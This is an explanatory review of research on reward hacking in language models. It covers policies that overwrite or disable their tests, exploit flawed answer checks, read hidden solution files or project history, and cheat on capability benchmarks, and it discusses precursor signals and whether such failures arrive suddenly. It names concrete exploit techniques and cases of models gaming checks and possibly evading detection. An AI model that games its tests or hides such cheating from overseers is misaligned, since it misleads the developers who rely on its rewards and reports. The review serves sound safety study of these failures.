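Raychev and colleagues ran each combination only once, and their gold model may have missed some flaws. Like some of the judges, it outputs only a verdict, so it may share their biases. In one setting where a 4B policy trained with a verdict-only judge, 94 percent of the stories at the peak began with the same line. Most readers would call that a defect, but the gold model still gave the stories high scores.

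These results also don't directly contradict Gao and colleagues, who found that both policies peaked at the same KL, not at the same step. If the 8B policy's KL grew faster than that of the smaller ones, it could have peaked earlier in training at a similar KL. Raychev and colleagues can't check this because they could not fully reconstruct how their stored KL values had been processed. No later study appears to have repeated Gao's comparison at matched KL with more than two policy sizes. For a developer deciding when to stop training, an earlier peak is a problem whether the larger policy exploits the judge at a lower KL or reaches the same KL in fewer steps.

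## Language models trained on exploitable tests and answer checks

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the learned reward model with an automatic check. They compare a final answer with a stored one, or run a program on sample inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses the result of the check as the proxy reward.

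Such a check covers only part of what the designer wants. A program can pass its tests by handling only the sample inputs. Programs also usually run alongside their tests, so they may be able to interfere with them, for instance by ending the run before a failure is recorded, making any two values count as equal, or changing the report of the results. Similarly, a model can answer a maths problem correctly without solving it if the answer has leaked into the question.

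Whether training reinforces an exploit depends on how the algorithm turns rewards into updates. Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close relative. GRPO samples several answers to the same problem and makes each one more or less likely according to its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of eight answers uses an exploit to pass and gets a reward of 1, while the other seven fail and get 0, the exploit's advantage is (1 − 0.125)/0.33 = 2.6. If four of the other answers had solved the problem properly, its advantage would be (1 − 0.625)/0.48 = 0.8. Training therefore reinforces an exploit most strongly on problems the policy rarely solves. But if none of the eight answers contains the exploit, training can't reinforce it.

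### A flawed test and a complete one

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang trained policies on 3,200 competition programming problems. The proxy reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete set with three known weaknesses. The true reward was the share passed in a complete set not used in training. The policies saw only the problem statement, which didn't mention the tests or their weaknesses. An attempt counted as a hack if it earned at least 0.8 on the proxy reward and less than 0.1 on the true reward.

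Their main policy was Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, an open programming model from 2024 with 14 billion parameters. Its proxy reward rose to 0.86, while its true reward peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. They define sustained hacking as hacks in at least 25 percent of attempts at two evaluations in a row, and it began near step 164. The hack rate levelled off at about 65 percent.

The true reward had therefore been falling for about 60 steps before sustained hacking began. During that time, the policy increasingly wrote programs that passed the flawed tests but only some of the complete tests. These programs passed too many of the complete tests to count as hacks, but training already favoured them over full solutions. A developer who watched only for outright hacks would have trained well past the best checkpoint.

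### Hack rates at 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters

With the same rewards and training budget, the final hack rate was 8 percent at 1.5 billion parameters, 48 percent at 7 billion and 65 percent at 14 billion. Beigi and colleagues also list a 32-billion-parameter model as trained but give no hack rate for it, so their results don't show whether the rate keeps rising beyond 14 billion.

They call the pattern threshold-like, but a steady rise with each doubling of model size fits the three points just as well. The hack rate rose by 18 percentage points per doubling between 1.5B and 7B, which is 2.2 doublings, and by 17 points in the single doubling from 7B to 14B.

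The 7B and 14B results may also not be comparable. The 7B figures match Beigi and colleagues' figures for the base model, while the 14B figures match those for a version trained further to follow instructions (instruction-tuned). They report that an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters hacked 48 percent of the time, less than the other instruction-tuned models of about its size. An instruction-tuned 7B Qwen model must therefore have exceeded 48 percent, which would make the real gap between 7B and 14B smaller than it looks.

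The difference between 1.5B and 7B is harder to dismiss. Base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families all ended with hack rates between 45 and 50 percent, so the result doesn't depend on a peculiarity of Qwen. Larger models presumably also solve more problems honestly, which should weaken the incentive to use exploits. Hacking increased anyway, so the ability to find the exploits probably mattered more in this environment.

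### A warning about 40 steps ahead

Beigi and colleagues also looked for a sign that appears before the hacking does. They showed saved copies of the policy the same set of programs, all of which passed the flawed tests but failed the complete ones. Each copy had to judge, without seeing any test results, whether a program solved the problem, whether a limited test would accept it, and whether there was a concrete way it could pass without solving the problem.

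Two other language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded every reply from 0 to 5. The precursor score is the share of programs for which a copy earned at least 4 on all three questions. On the first question, the graders looked for a clear and well-argued verdict, whether or not it was correct, so the name "correctness self-assessment" is slightly misleading.

With a threshold of 0.25, the three abilities emerged in sequence: clear verdicts on correctness near step 27, predictions of what the test would accept near step 47, and explanations of the exploit near step 103. The combined score passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking. That lead depends on both thresholds. Beigi and colleagues call the 0.35 threshold descriptive, though they report the same order for nearby values.

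The precursor score also helped predict later hacking among checkpoints with similar current hack rates. The researchers grouped 200 checkpoints from before the onset by precursor score and current hack rate, then recorded the hack rate 20 steps later. Among checkpoints with hacks in fewer than 5 percent of attempts, the later rate was 5 percent if the score was low and 37 percent if it was high. The later rate averaged only 25 percent among checkpoints that already hacked in 15 to 30 percent of attempts but had a low score. Successive checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so these 200 provide less evidence than 200 separate runs would.

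Reading the policy's reasoning would have given a weaker warning than questioning it directly, because about a third of the exploit explanations it gave when asked were missing from the reasoning it wrote while programming. There is also some evidence that the three measured abilities contribute to hacking and don't just accompany it. When the experimenters removed the patterns of internal activity associated with all three, the hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy without a test to exploit fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. However, ordinary failures increased.

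To compute the score, a developer first needs a collection of programs that exploit the test. A stronger test agent could supply these programs.

### Repairing the test during training

Near step 180, when 40 percent of attempts were hacks, Beigi and colleagues copied the policy and continued training each copy on a different reward. Three copies trained on tests with two of the three weaknesses repaired. The repairs did very little to reduce hacking: after 60 steps, the remaining exploit appeared in 49 to 61 percent of attempts, depending on the exploit, compared with a ceiling of about 65 percent on the unrepaired tests. The precursor questions about the remaining exploit again gave early warning, but only 12 to 17 steps ahead.

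The experimenters switched another copy to the complete tests. Its hack rate dropped from 40 to 6 percent within 20 steps and then to 3 percent, while its precursor score stayed near 0.73. After 80 steps they switched it back to the flawed tests, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the speed-up, because the policy already hacked in 3 percent of attempts when it was switched back, and the original run probably took many of its 164 steps to reach that rate.

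Even so, a policy can retain an exploit after a repaired reward lowers its hack rate. Of the rewards tested, only a random one brought the precursor score back to its honest baseline of about 0.15. A developer who repairs a reward halfway through a run would do better to restart from a checkpoint saved before the hacking began.

### From one model's warning to another's onset

The precursor score warns about the run in which the developer measures it, but it gives no date for a different planned policy.

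Models with similar scores can hack at different rates. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B model scored highest in the comparison, at 0.82, and hacked in 48 percent of attempts. The 14B Qwen model scored 0.78 and hacked in 65 percent. Beigi and colleagues suggest that Llama's safety training kept it from using exploits it could describe.

A model's score before training is even less useful for predicting whether it will hack. The 14B model, whose honest baseline was 0.15, went on to hack in most of its attempts, while the 1.5B model almost never hacked and finished at 0.10, only slightly below that baseline. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), which set the onset of hacking at 50 percent of rollouts, found that the hack rate before training isn't enough to predict it either.

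### Harder exploits and longer training

Unlike that size sweep, *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) varied the exploit and kept the model the same. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths problems whose text gave away the answer, either directly or as a calculation of one to three steps. An answer of 12, for example, might appear as 3 × 3 + 3.

When the answer was shown plainly, the reward nearly reached its maximum within a few training steps. Each extra step of calculation delayed this, but all four versions ended near 1.0. A short pilot run on the hardest version could have looked harmless, so in this case longer training would have served the same purpose as a stronger agent in exposing the reward hacking.

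The hint was part of every problem, and a 7B model can easily do three steps of arithmetic, so the policy always had the exploit available and the skill to use it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that training eventually finds every exploit. It also used only one model size, so it can't show whether a larger model would have learned the exploit faster. More encouragingly, a second language model that read the policy's reasoning caught the use of harder hints more readily, because the policy had to write out the calculation, though the second model often missed the use of plain hints.

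*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) reports a similar delay. The experimenters deliberately added a bonus for any answer containing the word "absolutely". Llama models with 8 billion parameters that reasoned before answering exploited the bonus sooner than those that answered directly, but both groups ended close to the maximum.

### When honest reward is scarce

Small models can also learn to hack quickly if the exploit is easy and the task is hard. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B on medium- and high-difficulty programming problems. The models could overwrite the function that tested their programs, though the instructions didn't suggest it.

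Both models tried to rewrite the tests from the first step, but mostly failed because the new tests still contained checks that their own programs could not pass. After about ten steps they switched to solving the problems honestly, with little success. From about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, now with versions that checked nothing, and hacking became their main approach. The pattern held across five seeds for each model. A developer who had stopped at step 20 would have seen attempted hacks decline and might have concluded that training was fixing the problem.

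Wu and Tang then varied how much reward the models could earn honestly. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them properly and never returned to hacking, but Llama, which solved fewer, did return. Wu and Tang also kept the problems fixed and varied the limit on how many correct answers could contribute to each update, from 50 down to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner both models began to hack.

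This second experiment is more informative because it changes neither the exploit nor the model's abilities. Skill at the task can evidently make a model less likely to hack, so a test with a stronger agent should include problems that are about as hard for that agent as the planned policy's problems are for the planned policy.

### A few cheating examples in earlier training

Developers often prepare a model for reinforcement learning by fine-tuning it on solutions written by a stronger model. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when some of those solutions cheat. Their task is an arithmetic game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model returns a solution file and a test file, and it can alter both. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward is 1 if the expression reaches the original target using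 each original number once, so the experimenters can compute it exactly for every attempt.

They first trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone. Then they took the models that had not hacked, fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, and repeated the reinforcement learning. As is common practice, they had kept every solution that passed the test, including about 190 (1.2 percent) that had passed by cheating. The table gives the hack rates.

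| Model | Parameters updated | Reinforcement learning alone | After fine-tuning with 1.2 percent cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | All | No hacking | Under 20 percent |
| Qwen2.5-3B | All | About 60 percent | Not in this comparison |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | All | No hacking | No sustained hacking |
| Qwen3-4B | All | No hacking | Under 20 percent |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Small added set | No hacking | 80 to 90 percent at its peak |
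| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Small added set | Learned to hack | Not in this comparison |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Small added set | No hacking | Near zero |
| Qwen3-8B | Small added set | No hacking | 80 to 90 percent at its peak |

With reinforcement learning alone, a 3B model hacked and both 8B models did not, so size does not explain which models hacked. After the fine-tuning, the larger models look more susceptible, except for Llama-3.1-8B. But Khalifa and colleagues updated all the parameters of the smaller models and only a small added set in the larger ones, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of training method.

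The smaller models' resistance also depended on the fine-tuning data. In another experiment, three 3B models trained on sets of 2,000 solutions, of which 5, 10 or 20 percent cheated. Llama-3.2-3B, whose hack rate had stayed below 20 percent before, reached about 80 percent with all three mixtures. The 5 percent mixture contained only 100 cheating examples, fewer than the original set, so the share of cheating examples seems to matter more than their number. In all three models, the 10 and 20 percent mixtures led to hacking sooner than the 5 percent mixture.

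Fine-tuning also changed how hacking affected the true reward. In the two models that hacked without fine-tuning, the true reward levelled off when hacking began. In the fine-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, the true reward fell as the policies stopped producing correct solutions they had produced earlier. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples and trained Qwen2.5-7B again, hacking stayed near zero and the true reward rose to about 0.78.

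The two models also used different exploits. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to hack on its own, replaced the problem's target with a number it could reach. Qwen2.5-7B, after fine-tuning, almost always disabled the test instead. A designer who used one model to predict how the other would cheat would have protected the wrong file. A stronger test agent should therefore go through the same fine-tuning as the planned policy, with the same data.

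### Open models outside production training

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models learned to hack in the environments it uses for production training, and that some bad behaviour then spread to unrelated tasks. Outsiders can't inspect those environments or models, so several groups have tried to produce reward hacking with open ones. Their mixed success shows what hacking requires besides a loophole.

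In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom published *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a reproduction from the UK AI Security Institute. They trained Olmo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion on competition problems with the same three kinds of weakness that Beigi and colleagues used. When the instructions described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to hack under most settings.

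When the models knew of the loopholes only from some 70,000 invented articles and papers in their earlier training, both Olmo models still learned to hack, with both seeds, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Size can't explain the difference, because the 20B GPT-OSS model didn't learn to hack, while the 7B and 32B Olmo models did. The GPT-OSS models were able to hack, since they did so once the instructions mentioned the loopholes. They had also already been through OpenAI's full training when they were trained on the documents, whereas the Olmo models had not yet learned to follow instructions.

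To get these results, Golechha and colleagues had to switch to harder problems, which made hacking more consistent, especially in the more capable models, in line with Wu and Tang's experiments. For the models that had only read the documents, they also encouraged more varied attempts. A weaker penalty for moving away from the starting policy made Olmo 32B learn to hack faster. More training did not always increase hacking. In several long runs, the reward fell to almost zero after the policy had learned to hack, and the hacking returned later. The final checkpoint can therefore be a poor guide to what happened during a run.

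GPT-OSS 120B did learn to hack without any hints in another set of environments. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (June 2026), Yudelson and Ivanov trained it and a larger model, Kimi K2.5, on a varied collection of exploitable programming tasks. They ordered the tasks to help the models discover exploits and applied no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Both models found exploits through reinforcement learning alone. In one environment, both found a single trick that worked everywhere, although the designers had varied the tests to prevent that.

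The same 120B model failed to discover hacking in one set-up and discovered it easily in another, so when a strong test agent finds no hack, the reason may lie more in the set-up than in the reward. The larger model, Kimi K2.5, did not always hack more. It never found the exploit in one of the environments where GPT-OSS did, perhaps because it had a weaker initial tendency to hack and was harder to train. In new environments both models attempted hacks much more often than before training, but they tended to try their first idea and stop if it failed.

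EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports the clearest negative result. The researchers built about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit, from trivial to difficult for the best open models. They tried many variations of reinforcement learning on Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and hacking developed very slowly or not at all unless they asked the models to hack. The models did slightly better on the exploitable tests than on the secure ones, but part of that gap came from honest programs with bugs that the exploitable tests missed.

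They then separated the ability to find exploits from the tendency to use them. After fine-tuning on half of the exploit types, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 percent of the unfamiliar types when told to look for them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25 percent and Qwen3 fewer than 5 percent. Two models that seem equally able to exploit a reward when a developer asks them to can therefore differ widely in how often they do so unasked.

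*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, however, describes a programming environment that induces hacking in Qwen3-4B, which is smaller than both models that EleutherAI trained with reinforcement learning. The policy only has to overwrite its tests, a simpler exploit than many of EleutherAI's 26, so the difference in results is more likely due to the difficulty of the exploit than to the size of the model.

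## Comparisons of released models

In most of the experiments so far, researchers trained agents on a flawed reward and watched for exploits. Other researchers instead give released models tasks that contain a loophole and count how often each model uses it. These studies can include far more capable models than outside researchers could train themselves, but their results conflict. Stronger models hack less in some studies and more in others.

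Released models of different sizes usually also differ in training data and safety training. They often come from different developers and may have encountered different flawed tests during reinforcement learning. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore draws no general conclusion about scale from differences in their hacking rates. The models also don't train on the tasks used to measure hacking, so the rates reflect behavior learned in earlier training.

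### Coding agents with visible and held-out tests

The 30 programming tasks in *SpecBench* range from a file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Agents can run visible tests that each cover one feature, while held-out tests combine features. In the database task, for example, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, but a held-out test may need both in one query. *SpecBench* defines the "reward hacking gap" as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of held-out tests passed.

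The comparison used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, as a rough measure of capability. Models with higher MMLU scores had smaller gaps between their scores on the visible and held-out tests. But every model passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap was close to 100 percent minus the held-out score. The trend therefore mostly shows that more capable models write better programs, which would be true even if no model ever tried to cheat.

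When the researchers inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. Far more often, the features worked separately but not together, as in a database that passed all the visible tests but only 35 percent of the held-out ones. The most striking exploit came from OpenAI's Codex, one of the stronger systems, which had been asked to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table, which passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, it had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out ones. The search procedure kept the table because it selected the candidate with the best score on the visible tests.

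The experiments with longer searches are more relevant to optimization power because the model stays the same. Extra search steps did not remove the gap, and it often grew in the worst runs.

### More reasoning before the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can set how much effort the models spend on it. Comparing two effort settings of one model holds its training constant, unlike comparing two different models.

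*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight environments with exploits that take little skill. In one, a sales agent that is short of its quota can log an invalid sale. In another, a data-entry agent finds one task file empty and can invent an answer, because the checker tests only the format. All six models tested at both low and high effort exploited the environments more often at high effort. If effort made no difference, the chance of six increases would be 1 in 64.

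However, the effect was weak. The error bars overlapped for three of the six models, and every model exploited at least one environment less with more effort. In the sales environment, more effort reduced exploitation by the Claude models but increased it by o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two Claude models also had their highest or joint-highest exploitation rates with reasoning switched off, so even within a single model, exploitation may not consistently rise or fall with effort.

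*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) found a much clearer increase on 1,000 logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes some trains and identifies the ones that go east. The model has to find a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The flawed check only tests whether the answer labels the given trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. To catch this, the researchers rename the trains and cars and check the same answer again, so that a list of names fails but a rule about red cars still passes.

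The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5 family. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of puzzles without a genuine solution on which the model took the shortcut.

| Model | Puzzles solved with a genuine rule | Shortcuts | Shortcuts per unsolved puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 55 percent | 0 | 0 percent |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 68 percent | 32 | 10 percent |
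| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 80 percent | 83 | 40 percent |
| GPT-5 | 82 percent | 4 | 2 percent |
| GPT-5-nano | 47 percent | 368 | 69 percent |

With more effort, GPT-5-mini solved more puzzles properly but also took more shortcuts. Larger models, however, took fewer shortcuts than smaller ones, with 4 for the largest and 368 for the smallest. So even on the same puzzles, with models from one developer, the effect of capability on hacking depends on whether the researcher varies effort or model size.

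Helff and colleagues suggest that some of the extra computation goes into finding shortcuts. Alternatively, GPT-5-mini may submit a wrong rule without testing it at low effort, whereas at high effort it tests the rule against the trains and, when the rule fails, submits the list instead. Without access to the model's reasoning, nobody outside OpenAI can tell which explanation is right.

### Harder tasks and better-hidden exploits

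*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta et al., 2026) planted exploits in text games so that a program could record every use of them. For instance, an agent playing the word-guessing game Wordle has access to a folder. One file in it contains the secret word, and another contains the game's source code, which has a bug that gives letters away.

One experiment made the games harder by cutting the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two, raising the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi from three to seven, and scrambling a sliding puzzle more thoroughly. Most of the five models hacked more as the games got harder. Another experiment kept Wordle the same but made the solution file harder to find in stages, from telling the agent where it was to encrypting it deep among decoys. Hacking became rarer as the file became harder to find. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 read the file every time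 when the instructions gave its location, and never when they had to look for it.

The effect of difficulty also appears in tasks closer to real work. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), agents building machine-learning models could take a planted shortcut. They took it less often with larger datasets, which make an honest solution easier to find. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) gave coding models bug-fixing tasks after removing every trace of the real fix from their environment. Nearly all the models looked for the fix anyway, mostly on the hardest tasks.

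Difficulty predicts hacking better than a model's general skill does. Roth and colleagues ranked 12 models by how often they hacked and by how often they won hack-free games. The correlation between the two average rates is 0.33, and it drops to 0.08 without the weakest player, Gemma 4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 58 percent of its hack-free games and hacked in 9.5 percent of its attempts, while GLM-5.1 won 57 percent and hacked in 25.9 percent. Twelve models are too few to rule out a moderate relation, and the win rate overstates the skill of a model that hacks mainly in games it would otherwise lose.

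The counts also include some harmless behaviour. The instructions did not forbid opening other files, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may read the solution file out of curiosity.

### The safety gridworlds as text games

AI Safety Gridworlds is a set of small grid games from 2017. Some of them have both a visible reward, which serves as the proxy, and a hidden score, which serves as the true reward. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the games into text and gave them to four released models without explaining the aim.

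In Boat Race, the agent is meant to complete laps of a track, and it earns proxy reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. GPT-5-mini ended up stepping on and off a single arrow, which earned it an average proxy reward of 9.4 and a true reward of 12.7. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and earned a proxy reward of 24.1 and a true reward of 48.4. Since completing laps earned more on both measures, a more skilled agent had no reason to use the exploit. Raising GPT-5-mini's effort from medium to high increased its true reward to 21.2, whereas in the train puzzles more effort had led it to take more shortcuts.

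Another game has a short path across a forbidden tile, and the proxy reward includes the penalty for crossing it only when a supervisor is present. GPT-4.1-mini earned a proxy reward of 14.8 and a true reward of 0.4, while the newer GPT-5-mini earned 28.1 and 13.4. Measuring hacking by the gap between proxy and true reward would show almost no change, from 14.4 to 14.7, even though true reward improved greatly.

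A model can also behave well by accident. In a game that tests whether agents accept interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a high true reward of 41.3 because it walked onto the tile that can shut the agent down. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an item to collect. A more capable model that recognized the tile might have avoided it, and would then have looked less safe.

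The models were not told the aim, so some of these failures may come from confusion. Çağatan and Zhao tested this by telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race. The model's true reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0, still far below that of the Thinking version, which was not given this instruction.

### Cheating in the measure of capability

Comparing hacking with capability requires a measure of capability that hacking doesn't distort. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that tests the abilities of AI models, reported that it had no such measure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives a model software tasks for which it knows how long people take, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its 50 percent time horizon. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard agent software. In one task,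 it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because no data remained for several informative long tasks. METR considers none of these figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the lowest figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6.

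The way cheating is scored can make hacking and capability appear related when they are not. Suppose two models could each solve 60 of 100 tasks honestly. The first never cheats and scores 60. The second cheats successfully on 20 of the tasks it could have solved and on 20 others. If cheating counts as failure, the second model scores 40 and looks weaker than the first. If cheating counts as success, it scores 80 and looks stronger. Discarding the 40 tasks it cheated on leaves 40 successes out of 60, or 67 percent, which also overstates its true rate of 60 percent.

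METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a different prompt might have changed all three estimates.

### Ability and willingness to exploit

A simple model accounts for much of the conflict. Suppose an agent first tries to do the task honestly and considers an exploit only if it fails. Let h be its chance of honest success, f its chance of finding a working exploit after a failure, and w its willingness to use one it has found. Then

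hacking rate = (1 − h) × f × w.

Greater capability raises both h, which reduces hacking, and f, which increases it. With w fixed at 0.5, a weak model (h = 0.2, f = 0.1) hacks 4 percent of the time, a middling model (h = 0.5, f = 0.6) 15 percent, and a strong model (h = 0.9, f = 0.9) 4.5 percent. Someone comparing only the first two models would conclude that capability increases hacking, and someone comparing only the last two would conclude that it reduces hacking.

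Two of the experiments by Roth and colleagues come close to changing h and f separately. Hacking rose when they made the games harder, which lowered h, and fell when they hid the file, which lowered f. Events also often happen in the predicted order. Gui observed that coding models typically began with an honest attempt and searched for the fix once that stalled. In some of the Wordle transcripts, however, the model looked through the files for hints as soon as it had read the rules.

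For the train puzzles, the last column of the table estimates f × w, because it covers only the puzzles a model did not solve. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini at high effort solved almost the same share honestly, but GPT-5 took the shortcut on 2 percent of the rest and GPT-5-mini on 40 percent. If GPT-5-nano can write out a list of trains, GPT-5 must be able to as well. The difference is therefore more likely to come from willingness, or from whether the model considers such an answer at all, than from skill.

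Training can greatly change a model's willingness to cheat from one release to the next. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined recent models' successful attempts at SWE-Bench Pro, a set of tasks from real software projects whose version history sometimes contains the answer. Language-model judges confirmed a violation only if they found evidence showing how the model cheated, that it did so knowingly, and that the cheating was relevant to the grade. The table shows the share of passed tasks with a confirmed violation.

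| Developer | Earlier model | Next model shown | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24 percent | Fable 5: 73 percent | Fable 5.1: 11 percent |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2 percent | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68 percent | GPT-6 Astra: 0 percent |

Hacking rose steeply with capability up to Fable 5 and Sol, but the latest models hacked less. They are very unlikely to have lost the ability to read a project's history, and they did not simply fail the tasks on which their predecessors had cheated. Fable 5.1 passed 36 of the tasks that Fable 5 had passed. Fable 5 had cheated on 24 of these and Fable 5.1 on 4, so Fable 5.1 passed at least 20 tasks without detected cheating on which Fable 5 had cheated.

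This makes the latest models look less willing to cheat, but Luo and colleagues present the figures as descriptive only. They did not equalize the models' access to the network or version history. The latest models may also cheat in ways the judges miss. METR warned in its report on Sol that if future models misbehaved much less often, they might have learned to evade detection.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, the second model was the first with further training that included reinforcement learning for reasoning. The exploit rate rose by 32 to 170 percent from the first model to the second. Part of the increase reflects greater ability, since some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the data-entry task to hack it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* suggests that safety training, by contrast, can partly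 suppress a model's use of exploits it understands.

Willingness to hack also depends on the task, so a single rate per model cannot describe it. In *BAITBENCH*, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest hacking rate of seven models, at 76 percent. On the very long programming tasks of *SWE-Marathon* (2026), its successor Opus 4.7 submitted work with an exploit in 0.5 percent of attempts, compared with 26 percent for GPT-5.5. The version change may explain part of the contrast between the two Opus results, but Roth and colleagues found similar differences between tasks for the same model. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's private instructions in 60 percent of its two-player attempts but opened hidden solutions in only 10 percent of the relevant single-player attempts.

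### From released models to a trained test agent

Unlike a released model, a stronger test agent is trained on the reward being tested, which changes its willingness to exploit it. If an exploit raises the reward, each update makes it more likely, whatever the agent's habits were at the start. The released OLMo-3 7B took no shortcuts in the train puzzles. Helff and colleagues trained an earlier version of this model, from before its final reinforcement learning, on the flawed check. At around step 250 its reward began to exceed its score on the renamed puzzles, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points on a scale of 10. In an otherwise identical run that rewarded only rules that survived renaming, the gap stayed near zero. The small models that Çağatan and Zhao trained on their grid games showed no gap between proxy and true reward before training, but developed one at every size from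 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

A low hacking rate in a released model is weak evidence that a reward is safe to train on. A high rate is more informative if the exploit earns reward. It shows that the model can already find the exploit without training on that task, so a training run starting from that model could reinforce the exploit from the first steps.

Exploits that earn no reward are a poor guide to which rewards are dangerous to train on. In *SWE-Marathon*, agents submitted 132 exploits in 1,300 attempts, and the checks caught every one. Training on those checks would make the same exploits rarer. A reward that models successfully exploit in only one attempt out of a hundred would be more dangerous to train on, although it would rank as safer in a comparison that also counted failed exploits.

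## Whether the drops in true reward are really sudden

Pan and colleagues define a phase transition as a capability threshold at which an agent's behaviour changes in kind and its true reward falls sharply. They also argue that such transitions come with little warning, meaning that no earlier measurement would have predicted them. The new behaviour, the steep fall and the lack of warning are separate claims, and any one of them can be true when the other two are false.

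### New behaviour, steep falls and missing warnings

A clear change in behaviour may barely lower the true reward. In the earlier ramp example, suppose the controlled car stops on the ramp and finishes its trip in 170 s while the other 20 cars take 50 s each. The mean trip then takes 55.7 s, compared with 55.6 s when all the cars merge.

The true reward can also fall steeply when existing behaviour changes only slightly, without any new behaviour. Suppose that cars controlled by larger networks follow the car ahead at slightly shorter distances. Trip times hardly change until the distance becomes too short for braking, and then the cars crash.

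A gradual fall in true reward can come without warning. In the two-dimensional example of Karwowski and colleagues' geometry, the true reward equals the proxy reward until training reaches the wall, then falls less than half as fast as it rose. The wall can't be predicted from either reward beforehand.

Whether there is a warning also depends on what the experimenter measures. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, the coding policies lost most of their true reward, but questions about the exploits gave a warning before sustained hacking began.

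### How Pan and colleagues identified the four transitions

Pan and colleagues marked the transitions with dashed lines on their plots, at network sizes where the behaviour also changed. They report no formal test for a break in the curves.

The claim that the behaviour is new is well supported in the on-ramp task, because anyone watching the rollouts can tell a merging car from a stationary one. The claim is more debatable in the COVID task, where the larger networks tightened the rules earlier, because that could be a new strategy or more of the old one.

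How steep a fall looks depends on how far apart the tested sizes are. If nine model sizes were spread evenly over a 10,000-fold range, for example, each model would have about three times as many parameters as the one before. A fall between two neighbouring points could be a sudden drop or a steady decline over that tripling in size. Without seed counts, a reader also can't tell whether the two points differ because of size or chance.

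The policies that Pan and colleagues labelled to test their anomaly detectors come closest to a record of individual runs, but they can't show whether policies really split into good and bad ones. There are only 10 to 23 per task, each with 5 or 32 rollouts. With 5 rollouts, the standard error of a policy's average true reward is 45 percent of the standard deviation across its rollouts, and with 32 it is 18 percent. More importantly, the researchers left out the policies they considered ambiguous, and removing the middle of any distribution makes it look like two separate groups.

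The claim that the drops come without warning has the least support. The reward curves show that true reward gave little warning, but they don't show whether other measurements would have given more.

### The measurement objection

A similar dispute concerns the abilities of language models. Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models (*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, 2022). Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these apparent jumps in ability come from the way researchers score the answers (*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, 2023).

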